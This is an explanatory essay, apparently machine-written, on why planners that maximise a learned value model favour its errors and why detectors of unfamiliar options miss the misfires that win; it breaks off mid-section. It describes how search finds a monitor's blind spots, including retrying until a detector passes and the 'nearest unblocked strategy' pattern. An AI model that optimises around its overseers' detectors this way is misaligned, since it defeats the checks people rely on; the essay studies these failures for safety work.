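# Why strong search finds failures of a learned value concept that detectors miss

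## What does it mean for a learned value concept to stop applying, and how could a detector notice?

Some AI systems decide what to do by search: they generate candidate actions or plans, score each one, and carry out the one with the highest score. When the goal is something people care about, such as a helpful answer or a healthy patient, nobody can write the score as a formula, so engineers train a machine to estimate it from examples of human judgement. The estimate is reliable only for options reasonably like those examples. A wide search will also find options unlike them, some of which will score higher than they should. An obvious safeguard is to add a second component that detects and flags such options. Whether this works under strong search is an open question in AI safety, and research on it draws on work in adversarial attacks, statistics and chatbot training.

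### Learning a value concept from examples

The reward models used in training chatbots are a familiar kind of learned score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and a large collection of such choices becomes the training data. The reward model is a function U that gives each reply a number, and training adjusts U until the numbers account for the choices as well as they can. The standard assumption is

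P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b))))

so a reply that scores two points higher than its rival should win about 88% of the time. Nothing in this procedure tells the model why the person preferred one reply. It picks up whatever features tend to go along with winning.

Human concepts are loose in much the same way. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that every concept outside mathematics refers only to a collection of correlated features. In their example, people before the twentieth century defined death as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a person whose heart had stopped also stayed unresponsive, and their brain began to decay. After medical advances, a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking around the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Stuart Armstrong,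 a coauthor of the paper, calls this model splintering. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone built a goal. Doctors repaired the concept of death by redefining it as brain death, and they may have to redefine it again if anyone learns to reconstruct a brain.

Learned concepts can splinter over much smaller changes, because training tends to settle on the simplest feature that fits the examples. Franklin and colleagues recall a medical classifier that seemed good at spotting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat it. It was therefore no help with patients who still needed a diagnosis. The features that might stop occurring together are also hard to list in advance. On AXRP, Armstrong describes a simple task in which each image shows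 the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any single curve of either digit as a feature. There are hundreds of such features, and only later data show which of them stop occurring together.

### A planner in a hospital

A hospital might install an AI system to choose treatments. Its designers want patients to be well but cannot measure that directly, so they train a model on past records of vital signs (such as blood pressure and oxygen level), patients' reports of how they felt, and clinicians' judgements of who was doing well. In those records, normal readings, good reports and real recovery nearly always occur together, and the model learns its concept "the patient is well" from that correlation. The system then compares treatment plans, including combinations that no doctor in the records tried.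 Some of these combinations would return the readings to normal while the patient got worse.

The true value of a plan x, V(x), is how good the plan is by the standard the designers intended. The system cannot observe it. The value model, U(x), is a learned function that estimates V(x); a reward model is one kind of value model. A planner is any process that generates candidate plans and chooses among them by their scores under U. A misfire is a plan that scores high under U but has low true value, such as giving a drug that steadies the readings but damages the heart.

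A detector is a test that flags options on which nobody should trust the value model. A miss is a misfire that the detector passes as familiar. The detector judges whether U can reliably evaluate a plan, not whether the plan is good, so it should flag an excellent new treatment as well as a harmful one.

Medicine has produced such misfires without any AI. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In heart trials of 1989 and 1992, treatment suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from them. The drug 546C88, which blocks the body's production of nitric oxide, brought more patients with severe sepsis out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* reports that the 2004 trial randomised 797 patients with septic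 shock. After 28 days, 59% of those on the drug had died, against 49% on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Most of the extra deaths came from cardiovascular failure, possibly because the drug tightened the blood vessels too much. If that explanation is right, the effect that improved the readings also killed the patients. Researchers chose 546C88 for sound physiological reasons, not by scoring a million candidates, so the case shows that a treatment can improve the readings of real patients while increasing deaths, but not how often a search would find such treatments.

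### Three ways to build a detector

One design measures familiarity, or how closely an option resembles the training data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) sorts the practical methods into four families. Classification methods treat a model's low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Density methods estimate how common each region of the data is and flag inputs from sparse regions. Distance methods flag inputs that are far from the training examples, usually as measured by a neural network's internal features. Reconstruction methods compress and rebuild an input, and rely on the result being different for unfamiliar data. In the hospital, a distance detector would flag a plan if its drugs, doses and predicted readings were far from anything in the records.

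The weak point of a distance detector is its choice of features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to separate cats from dogs, so the network represented the dogs much as it did the cats. A better distance measure would only partly help, because on the harder test sets even a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images could not cleanly separate them using the network's features. The hospital's value model could have the same problem. If no patient in the records had normal readings for a bad reason, training did not require the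 model to distinguish such a patient from a healthy one.

Another kind of detector measures disagreement among several value models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and treats a wide spread in their scores as a warning. In *RewardUQ* (2026), the average over the models serves as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models, trained on identical data on top of one shared language model, whose scores for the same answers had variances between 3 and 14. Some of the spread can be misleading, because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores. Two models can agree on every comparison while their scores for every answer differ by five points, so *RewardUQ* adds a training term to keep the scores centred. A more serious limit is that all the models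 can make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that the method never compares an input with the training data, and that models that have learned very similar solutions give a narrow spread even when they are all wrong. Ten hospital models might differ over a plan that restores blood pressure while the patient complains of feeling worse, because some give more weight to the reading and others to the complaint. If the plan includes a drug that also lifts the patient's mood, all ten may give it a high score.

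The remaining design is abstention, in which the system declines to judge an option and does not act on it without further information. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) names two traditional grounds for abstaining: ambiguity, when a model cannot tell which of the known answers is right, and novelty, when the case is unlike anything in its training. The strictest rule keeps every hypothesis that fits all the training data and gives a verdict only where they all agree. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces this rule to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). For example, "well means normal readings" and "well means working organs" both fit the hospital's records but disagree about a drug that only steadies the readings, so the system would refer a plan to use that drug to a doctor. The strict rule covers all such hypotheses, while an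 ensemble compares only the few that training happened to reach.

If the correct standard is among the hypotheses, the strict rule never gives a wrong verdict. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) can therefore grade such a learner only on how often it abstains. It may abstain very often, because if the set of hypotheses is flexible enough, at least two of them will disagree about nearly any plan that is not already in the records, and the planner will almost never do anything new.

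### Change that arrives and change that the search makes

A value concept can stop applying because the world changes, as when a hospital takes in a different population, buys a new laboratory test, or meets a new disease. *Validation is not enough* notes that the usual tests of a clinical AI estimate its performance under conditions similar to the test data, and that everyday clinical use rarely preserves those conditions. Detectors have caught changes like these. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, where a monitoring system detected shifts in demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests without using data on patient outcomes. Updating the prediction model in response significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

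Other changes come from the system itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contrasts the two kinds of change. A crash predictor is trained only on summer data, and the roads will be snowy in winter whether or not anyone uses it. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away readers who are hard to predict, which changes the data it sees. On AXRP, Armstrong gives an example closer to the hospital one. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word match perfectly until the AI gains the ability to edit the text. It can then produce unsmiling faces marked "happy".

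A planner can change which plans its value model has to get right without altering anything in the world, by generating more plans and keeping the ones that score best. Something similar happens when chatbots are trained. Ackermann and colleagues describe replies that drift away from those the reward model learned from. The score keeps rising while the quality people perceive levels off or falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes this to optimisation using the reward model in regions that the preference data barely constrain. Collecting more of the original data may not fix it. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the original replies is generally not the one that best fits the later replies, assuming no model in the available class matches human judgement exactly.

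The best-known products of a search against a model are adversarial examples. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify it or misbehave. It separately defines "out-of-distribution" data, the technical name for unfamiliar inputs, as data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment, than the training data.

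That second definition describes only natural change, and a detector that does well on natural change may be of little use against a search, partly because a detector's accuracy depends on where its test cases come from. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five copies of a network that predicts the consequences of actions. In situations like those that arise when a system carries out its task, disagreement among the copies tracked their actual error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.678. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, too weak to support any conclusion. Because random actions don't come from a search, this is evidence about how well a detector's accuracy carries over to new cases, but it doesn't directly measure how a planner would affect that accuracy.

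The other part of the reason is how the cases arise. Snow falls on a road whether or not the detector would recognise it, but a planner that discards flagged plans and keeps looking will end up with a plan the detector did not flag. The detector's blind spots therefore help determine which plan is chosen. Testing on new hospitals or diseases does not reproduce that dependence.

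## Why does choosing the highest-scoring option favour the value model's mistakes?

A planner that keeps the highest-scoring plan usually ends up with one that is both better than average and overrated. A plan's score U is its true value V plus the value model's error X. A plan can come top because V is high, X is high, or both are somewhat high, since a point of error raises the score as much as a point of true value. "Noise" here means variation in the error from plan to plan. A trained value model usually gives the same plan the same score every time, so scoring the winner again would not reveal its error.

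### Unbiased scores still disappoint

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the highest-scoring plan is overrated on average even if the scores have no bias, meaning that the error on any plan chosen before scoring averages zero. In its simplest case, three plans each have a true value of zero, and their scores are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each score averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a planner that takes the winning score at face value overestimates its plan by 0.85 on average.

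This argument covers the general case. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best plan. The best plan's score equals its true value on average, and its true value is at least as high as the winner's. So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true value. The two are equal on average only if noise never gives another plan a higher score than the best plan.

The gap shrinks when the plans' true values differ, because noise is then less likely to determine which plan scores highest. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the original figures to a simulation error. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart,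 the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time.

Comparing more plans makes the largest error larger. The chance that a single normal error exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). With K plans, the largest error should be near the level that about one plan in K exceeds. Setting K · e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 ln K). Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation holds only for large K. It is quite inaccurate for the small numbers of candidates that many systems use.

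| Plans compared (K) | Average largest error, in standard deviations | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Going from a thousand plans to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. This assumes the errors are normally distributed, and K counts only plans with independent errors. Fifty small variations on one plan share most of its error, so they add little.

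Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256 questions, it did so by 1 to 5 points. Part of this overstatement comes from reusing the same questions every round, but the effect was also large within single rounds. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over its round's average was only 1 to 51% of its measured lead.

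### A disappointed planner may still have chosen well

Searching can still be worthwhile. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in the over-optimistic forecast, not in the decision. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures support this. When the plans have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time. Even if every wrong pick were the worst plan, the average result would be 0.46, compared with zero for picking at random.

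Wider search can keep paying too. Suppose true values vary across plans with standard deviation s, errors vary with standard deviation e, and both are normal and independent. In Hu and Tang's model, the winner then beats the average plan by

true value: κ · s² / √(s² + e²)

error: κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the middle column of the table. With s = e = 1 and a thousand plans, the winning score is about 4.6 above average and half of that is real. More search buys more error and more true value in a fixed proportion.

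This defence assumes that the value model is equally noisy about every plan. Suppose instead that five plans are worth 10 each and have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while another five are worth −20 each and have errors with a standard deviation of 100. The best of the good five will score about 12. That is only about a third of a standard deviation above a bad plan's true value, so each bad plan has about a 63% chance of scoring below 12. The chance that all five do is 0.63⁵, or about 0.10. The planner therefore picks a bad plan about nine times in ten, typically one with a score around 100. Its average result is about −17, which is worse than the −5 it would average by picking at random from the ten.

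In the hospital, the value model is least reliable about untried combinations of drugs, so ranking by raw score risks favouring those combinations whether or not they are any good.

A random pick can also be the wrong comparison, because doing nothing is often an option. Suppose every proposed change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise in its score, and the planner adopts the best-scoring change whenever it appears to help. A single proposal appears to help 16% of the time. With four independent proposals, at least one appears to help half the time, and with sixteen, 94% of the time. Each adoption lowers performance but is recorded as a gain. Hu and Tang found that, after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposed rewrites improved on the current instruction, so a shortage of good proposals is plausible. Still, their loops did not generally collapse, and the stricter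 acceptance rules they tested did no better over whole runs than accepting any measured gain.

### Treating a very high score as evidence of error

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods, which combine each score with what the planner already knows about plans of that kind. If true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and a score's error has standard deviation e, the best estimate of true value is

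m + w · (U − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

The estimate pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls noisy scores furthest. In the example of ten plans, true values average −5 and have a standard deviation of 15. For a noisy plan that scores 100, w is 225/10,225, or 0.022, and the estimate is −2.7. For a reliable plan that scores 12, w is 0.98 and the estimate is 11.7, so the reliable plan now ranks well ahead. A noisy plan would have to score above 750 to beat it, which would require an error nearly eight times the standard deviation of its noise.

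If all the scores are equally noisy and the planner has the same prior expectations of every plan, the correction changes the forecast but not the ranking. It improves decisions by discounting less reliable scores more heavily, so it can fail when the planner misjudges how reliable a score is. If the planner believes the noisy plan's error has a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 100, w rises to 0.69, the estimate becomes 68, and the planner picks the bad plan after all. Overestimating the spread of true values by a factor of ten does the same damage, because only the ratio of s to e matters. A search over many plans will tend to find the ones whose error the planner has underestimated.

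The correction can work well when someone can measure the noise. Hu and Tang estimated it from the answers to individual questions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them brought the average to within 0.6 points of the truth. Estimates from a single run were much less precise. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, adds that common bias corrections increase the variance of an estimate, sometimes so much that nobody can tell whether the winning treatment is worth adopting. The hospital planner is in a worse position than either study because it has no equivalent of a separate set of 600 questions to reveal the true value of an untried plan.

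### Noise, and scores that fail at the extremes

Shrinking the scores deals with noise around a basically sound measure, but it does not repair a measure that stops working. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect described so far. Selecting on an imperfect score also selects for its noise, and no inexact measure escapes this.

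*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the score no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because the learned relationship is too simple. Suppose the true benefit of a drug at dose x is x − x²/10, but the hospital's records contain only doses between 0 and 1. In that range, the straight-line score U = x is off by at most 0.1. The true benefit peaks at dose 5, returns to zero at dose 10 and falls to −20 at dose 20, while the score keeps rising. A Bayesian planner that estimated its error from the records would barely discount the score at dose 20. The relationship itself can also change, as when a wind gauge starts to read low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

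*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without students learning more. The septic shock drug 546C88 may be another example, since it raised blood pressure but also increased deaths. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

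A planner can run into extremal and causal failures just by searching widely enough, while adversarial failures require another agent with a different goal. Extremal and causal failures are also the cases in which a high-scoring plan can be worse than the plans people already use.

### When does harder selection stop paying?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens to V as a planner demands ever higher U. They first assumed that the error is independent of true value. In that case, the outcome depends on the tails of the error and true-value distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

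Normally distributed errors have a light tail. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. A high score is therefore more likely to come from a moderately large true value plus a moderately large error than from one enormous error. If true value has no upper limit, the expected V of the selected plans rises without limit as selection gets stronger.

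A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error has a heavy tail and true value V has a sufficiently lighter one, a single huge error is the most likely explanation of a huge score. As search selects for higher scores, the expected V of the chosen plan eventually falls back to the average of all plans. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

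Kwa and Thomas introduced the idea of catastrophic Goodhart in the blog post *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, where a commenter objected that ending up no better off than without selection isn't very bad. Kwa and Thomas replied that they meant "catastrophic" as in "catastrophic forgetting", a machine learning term for a model losing a skill completely. They also suggested that a random outcome could itself be a disaster if a very capable AI produced it.

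*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies cases where true value, V, lies between fixed limits. With exponential errors, stronger selection raises V until it plateaus, which the paper calls weak Goodhart. With heavy-tailed power-law errors, V rises and then drops sharply back towards the unselected average as selection gets stronger, which the paper calls strong Goodhart.

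Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that if the score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 across all plans, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. By the same formula, picking the best of 1,000 plans would require about 0.9999995, which no reward model trained on human preferences is likely to come near.

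To check whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random and generated text. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which would be reassuring if the errors were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are, because other researchers have seen quality fall when a system optimises hard against a small reward model.

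If the error depends on true value, search can lose its unlimited improvement even when the errors look harmless. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value, V, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The error averages zero at every level of V and its tail is light. But a plan outside the middle range can score above 5 only if its true value is above 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million plans. About one plan in 200 is in the middle range and scores above 5 through a lucky error, so almost every top scorer is mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say that expected V approaches 0 as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, because plans near the top of the middle range need slightly less luck, but in either case the improvement is limited. Expected V would rise without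 limit if *every* plan had the larger error, so making the value model perfectly accurate about exceptional plans has made the search much less useful.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the errors again average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have a heavier tail for worse plans. Harder selection then drives expected V down without limit. Checking the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that dependence between true value and error does little damage if the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than error does. V then keeps rising, though at a different rate. When they combined a light-tailed true value with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest on the worst plans, selection pushed V towards its minimum.

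Splitting a score into true value plus error may be misleading. Another commenter on Kwa and Thomas's post argued that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in different settings, as splintered concepts do. Independent noise describes that poorly. Kwa and Thomas largely agreed. They had set out to model regressional Goodhart, and they think extremal Goodhart matters more overall.

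A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how abrupt such a failure can be. In it, a recommendation algorithm adjusts what it shows to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose among versions of the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which many engineers would accept. Yet the version that the measure ranked first scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

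### What happens to the things a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how optimization can cause harm even when the score has no noise. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The score counts only some of these attributes. Lowering an uncounted attribute frees resources to raise a counted one, so if the optimization converges, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

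One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. True value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that counts only revenue and engagement would end up with about 7.1 of each. If the other two attributes can fall no lower than zero, true value is then 14.1.

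That is worse than the ideal, but not necessarily worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition for serious harm and call it compactness. Roughly, it requires that no attribute can increase or decrease forever while the world stays feasible and its true value stays above some fixed level. If the condition holds, optimising an incomplete score can push true value below any level, as long as an uncounted attribute can fall far enough.

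Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the uncounted attribute may not be able to fall very far. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the optimiser counts only happiness and ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any account of value that limits how bad things can get, even though optimising an incomplete score can also do harm in a world with such a limit.

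Neth proposes a simpler test, called Actual Balance. A case meets it when some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the score will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The hospital plausibly meets this test, because its patients have some organ function that the readings do not capture, and no blood pressure reading would make up for losing all of it. However, the result concerns only the long run and does not show how much search that takes. The trade-offs are also an assumption. As one reader of Kwa and Thomas's post complained, the original model rules out improvements that make nothing else worse, and such improvements do exist.

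A score can fail even when it leaves nothing out. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a post from the group Dovetail Research, describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An AI's value model agrees exactly on the first three but gives the collision a score of 1, so a strong enough optimizer will choose it. The accompanying paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), proves that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, any test that tolerates disagreement about even one state will let through some value model of this kind. According to the post, this shows only that such value models exist. It is unknown whether training is likely to produce one.

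Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise, because nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful. Neth suggests a more modest policy of optimising until things start to get worse, then stopping to build a better score. For that to work, the AI must let people switch it off, and people must be able to tell that true value is falling while the score is still rising.

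## Why do the mistakes that win also look familiar to the detector?

A planner without a detector looks for the plan with the highest score U. Adding a detector limits the search to plans that the detector passes. The detector removes every misfire it recognises, so any misfire that still wins is one it missed. This is true by definition, and it would hardly matter if misses never occurred. How often they occur depends on how many plans the planner compares.

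### A detector that catches 99% of misfires

Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 is a misfire with a score of 8, and the scores of all other plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector catches 99% of the misfires. The planner discards every flagged plan and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains.

An ordinary plan scores above 8 less than once in a quadrillion draws, so a miss wins whenever the candidates include one. Each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being a miss (1/10,000 × 1/100). With K candidates, a miss therefore wins with probability

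1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^K

The table gives this probability, along with the figures for no detector and for a much better one.

| Plans compared (K) | No detector | Detector catches 99% | Detector catches 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

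The catch rate is the same within each column. Testing the first detector on fresh misfires after the search over ten million plans would give 99% again, even though that search almost always ends in a misfire. Ten million candidates include about 1,000 misfires. The detector flags about 990 of them, and just one of the remaining ten is enough for the search to end in a misfire.

The detector lets the planner search a million candidates, rather than 10,000, before its chance of picking a misfire reaches 63%. Each further tenfold increase in search requires a tenfold cut in the detector's miss rate to keep the risk the same.

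If a detector missed no failures, the risk would be zero at any K and more search would only help. The best of ten million plans would be an ordinary one with a score of about 5.3. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give proof checkers as a real example. Any proof the checker accepts is correct, and if it wrongly rejects some good proofs, the system can generate more, but there is no such checker for whether a patient is well.

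Testing is also a weak way to show that a detector has no misses. If it catches all of 1,000 test misfires, its true miss rate could still be about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example, a miss rate that high would give a miss a 95% chance of winning at ten million candidates. To be equally confident that the risk was no more than 10%, testers would need the detector to catch all of about 30,000 misfires.

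The calculation treats candidates as independent draws, so it can overstate the risk. If a million candidates consist of 10,000 plans with 100 near-copies of each, and the detector treats all copies of a plan alike, the risk falls from 63% to 1%. The calculation can also understate the risk, because a planner that starts with promising plans and keeps improving them may reach a misfire much sooner than random draws would.

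### Which misses matter

A single catch rate also doesn't show how high the missed misfires score. Suppose the 1% of misfires that get past the detector all score 3 instead of 8. The catch rate is still 99%, but a search over 10,000 plans will almost always include an ordinary plan that scores above 3. The missed misfires will then almost never win, and a wider search makes them even less likely to win.

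Research on language models has made this point precise. A common way to get better answers is to generate many and let a verifier, such as a set of software tests or another language model, choose one. A verifier checks whether an answer is right, while a detector checks whether the value model can be trusted, but selection affects both in the same way. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives exact success rates for two ways of choosing. If the system submits a random accepted answer, its accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. If it submits the top-scoring answer, its accuracy approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

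If the hospital's planner picked at random among the plans the detector passed, it would carry out a bad one about once in a million decisions, however many plans it generated. The risk in the table comes from choosing the plan with the highest score.

Success in a small search is therefore poor evidence about a large one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove this for systems that keep drawing answers until one clears a threshold on the verifier's score. For any record of accuracy up to some computing budget, two verifiers can fit the record equally well, yet as the threshold rises further, accuracy would reach 100% with one and fall to zero with the other. If a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be right, accuracy can't fall, but it may still stay where it is or climb to 100%. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-K, which draws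 K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Small searches are a poor guide to large ones because light filtering depends on how the verifier treats its worst-scoring answers, and heavy filtering on how it treats its best-scoring ones.

Checking each plan twice would help the hospital less if both checks made the same errors, and errors do tend to repeat. Two detectors that each caught 99% of misfires would together catch 99.99% if their errors were independent, and the risk at ten million plans would fall to 10%. In Iyengar's data, however, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when models rank 128 of their own answers. More checking made the rankings steadier, but some wrong answers still scored above right ones.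 The paper estimates that with enough checking, this consistent bias would account for 91 to 99% of the remaining ranking error.

### Three ways for selection to find the blind spots

Designers can connect a detector to a planner in several ways, and selection can find its blind spots in all of them.

**The detector's score is part of the objective.** Designers might subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from U and have the planner maximise the result. The search then favours plans whose unfamiliarity the detector underestimates, just as it favours plans whose value U overestimates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, subjectively rates alignment methods by how likely the main AI system is to exploit a helper model. It rates the risk highest where the helper supplies the training signal, and lower where people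 use the helper only to audit the finished system.

**The planner discards flagged plans and tries again.** Here the planner gets no reward for making plans look familiar, but it stops searching only when a plan passes the detector. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosts much of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, describes what tends to happen next. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and the AI plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it plans to use cocaine. When they penalise every drug they can list, it starts to research a new one. Later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each ban removes a plan but not the reason it scored well, and that reason usually applies to similar plans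 too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a plan people needed to ban probably had a high score to begin with, so a close substitute is likely to score highly too.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the downside of retrying on programming problems. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each problem and took the first that passed a limited set of tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether that program worked. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty one lost between zero and eight points, depending on the setting. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a faulty program was high and the model was weak, the best number could be zero. Problems that take many attempts are usually the hard ones, and on those a passing program is more likely to be faulty.

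Developers can create the same pressure by hand if they keep adjusting a planner until the alarm stops, because they are then searching for something the alarm misses. The FAR.AI article points out that even a tool meant only for evaluation comes under some pressure if its results decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings.

**A detector that shares the value model's features can miss winning misfires even when the planner ignores it.** Suppose the hospital records the detector's warnings but never acts on them. The planner then chooses purely by U, but the detector may still miss many of the winning misfires if it relies on the same internal features as U. *CORE* (2026) describes an extreme case, detectors that read only a classifier's outputs and so miss any unfamiliar image that produces a confident output. Li and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the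 dogs that barely registered on their distance detector: training never required the network to tell such images from familiar ones. A detector that treated confident, high outputs from the hospital's value model as a sign of familiarity would tend to pass the plans that the planner prefers.

Detectors that use more of a network's features have a related problem. Li and colleagues tested a standard distance detector on four image networks. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised its score by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features chosen for one collection of images made the detector worse on others. To choose features this way, the hospital would have to know in advance what kind of strange plan to expect.

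These differences affect which repairs can work. Building the detector from separate data, such as laboratory tests that the value model never used, addresses the features the two share. But a search that discards flagged plans can still find plans the new detector misses. Hiding the detector's score from the planner doesn't prevent this, because the planner only has to keep proposing plans until one passes.

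### The patient who is average in every way

A plan that the detector misses can look more familiar to it than any real patient does. It doesn't have to be a strange plan that narrowly escapes detection.

Suppose the hospital uses a density detector on the predicted readings. There are 20 readings, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently and normally. The logarithm of the density (how concentrated the data are around a point) is then a constant minus half the squared distance from the average:

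log p(x) = constant − (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₀²)/2

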